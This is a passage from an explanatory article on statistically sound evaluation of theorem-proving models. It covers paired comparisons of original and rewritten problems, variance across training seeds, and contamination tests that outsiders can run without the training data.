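Training also adds random variation. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, four models trained identically except for the random seed scored 84%, 81%, 79% and 55% on one test of recognising true theorems. Tests that involve training new provers therefore need several training runs of each version.

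Pairing each problem with an equivalent version lets an evaluator detect smaller effects. Suppose an evaluator writes an equivalent version of each of 244 problems, as Olejniczak and colleagues did. The prover solves 220 originals (90.2%) and 208 rewritten versions (85.2%). These counts are invented.

| | Rewritten version solved | Rewritten version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 204 | 16 |
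| Original failed | 4 | 20 |

The prover's score dropped 4.9 points on the rewritten problems, with a margin of error of 3.5 points when each original is paired with its rewrite. Of the 244 pairs, 224 gave the same result both times and contain no evidence of a change in either direction. In the other 20, the prover solved only the original 16 times and only the rewrite 4 times. If rewriting made no difference, each of these 20 would be like a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time. Treating the originals and rewrites as two unrelated sets of problems would widen the margin to 5.8 points, and chance could then easily explain the drop.

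The same method can compare two provers. Of the nine problems in the original miniF2F that only one prover solved, Leang and colleagues' larger Pythagoras-Prover solved eight and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved one. Equally good provers would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. On the altered benchmark, the split was 12 to 5, and one at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because the two altered versions of each original problem are not independent. The altered benchmark therefore produces more disagreements but weaker evidence that one prover is better, although Leang and colleagues present it as better at telling strong provers apart.

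### What outsiders can test

Someone without access to the training data can still run several of these tests.

| Test | What an outsider can do | What the developer would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld range | Train a small prover, if the generator is public | The generator, its settings, and provers trained with and without the withheld part |
| Second generator | Test the finished prover on theorems from new generators | Provers trained on each source separately |
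| Fresh test set | The whole test | Nothing beyond access to the prover |
| Amount of synthetic data | Very little | Versions of the prover trained on different amounts |
| Distance | Check how predictable the model finds each test statement, if it reveals probabilities | The distance from each benchmark problem to its nearest training example |
| Controls | The whole test | The budget and result for every problem |

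An outsider can also compare a prover's output with published proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) did this for seL4, an operating system kernel whose correctness proofs are public. Close matches occurred only among proofs of one or two lines, and just 16.7% of those short proofs were identical to the published ones. This is evidence against copying, but it doesn't rule out overfitting to a generator.

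Open releases make more of the tests possible. Leang and colleagues have published their models and data, so anyone could measure how far each miniF2F problem is from their training set. But a problem far from that set might still closely resemble one in Qwen3's own training data, which the release does not include.

Developers who want to keep their data secret could still publish the distances. They could also publish the result of every attempt on every problem, because percentages alone don't allow a paired comparison. Outsiders would have to trust the distances unless developers let an independent evaluator calculate them.
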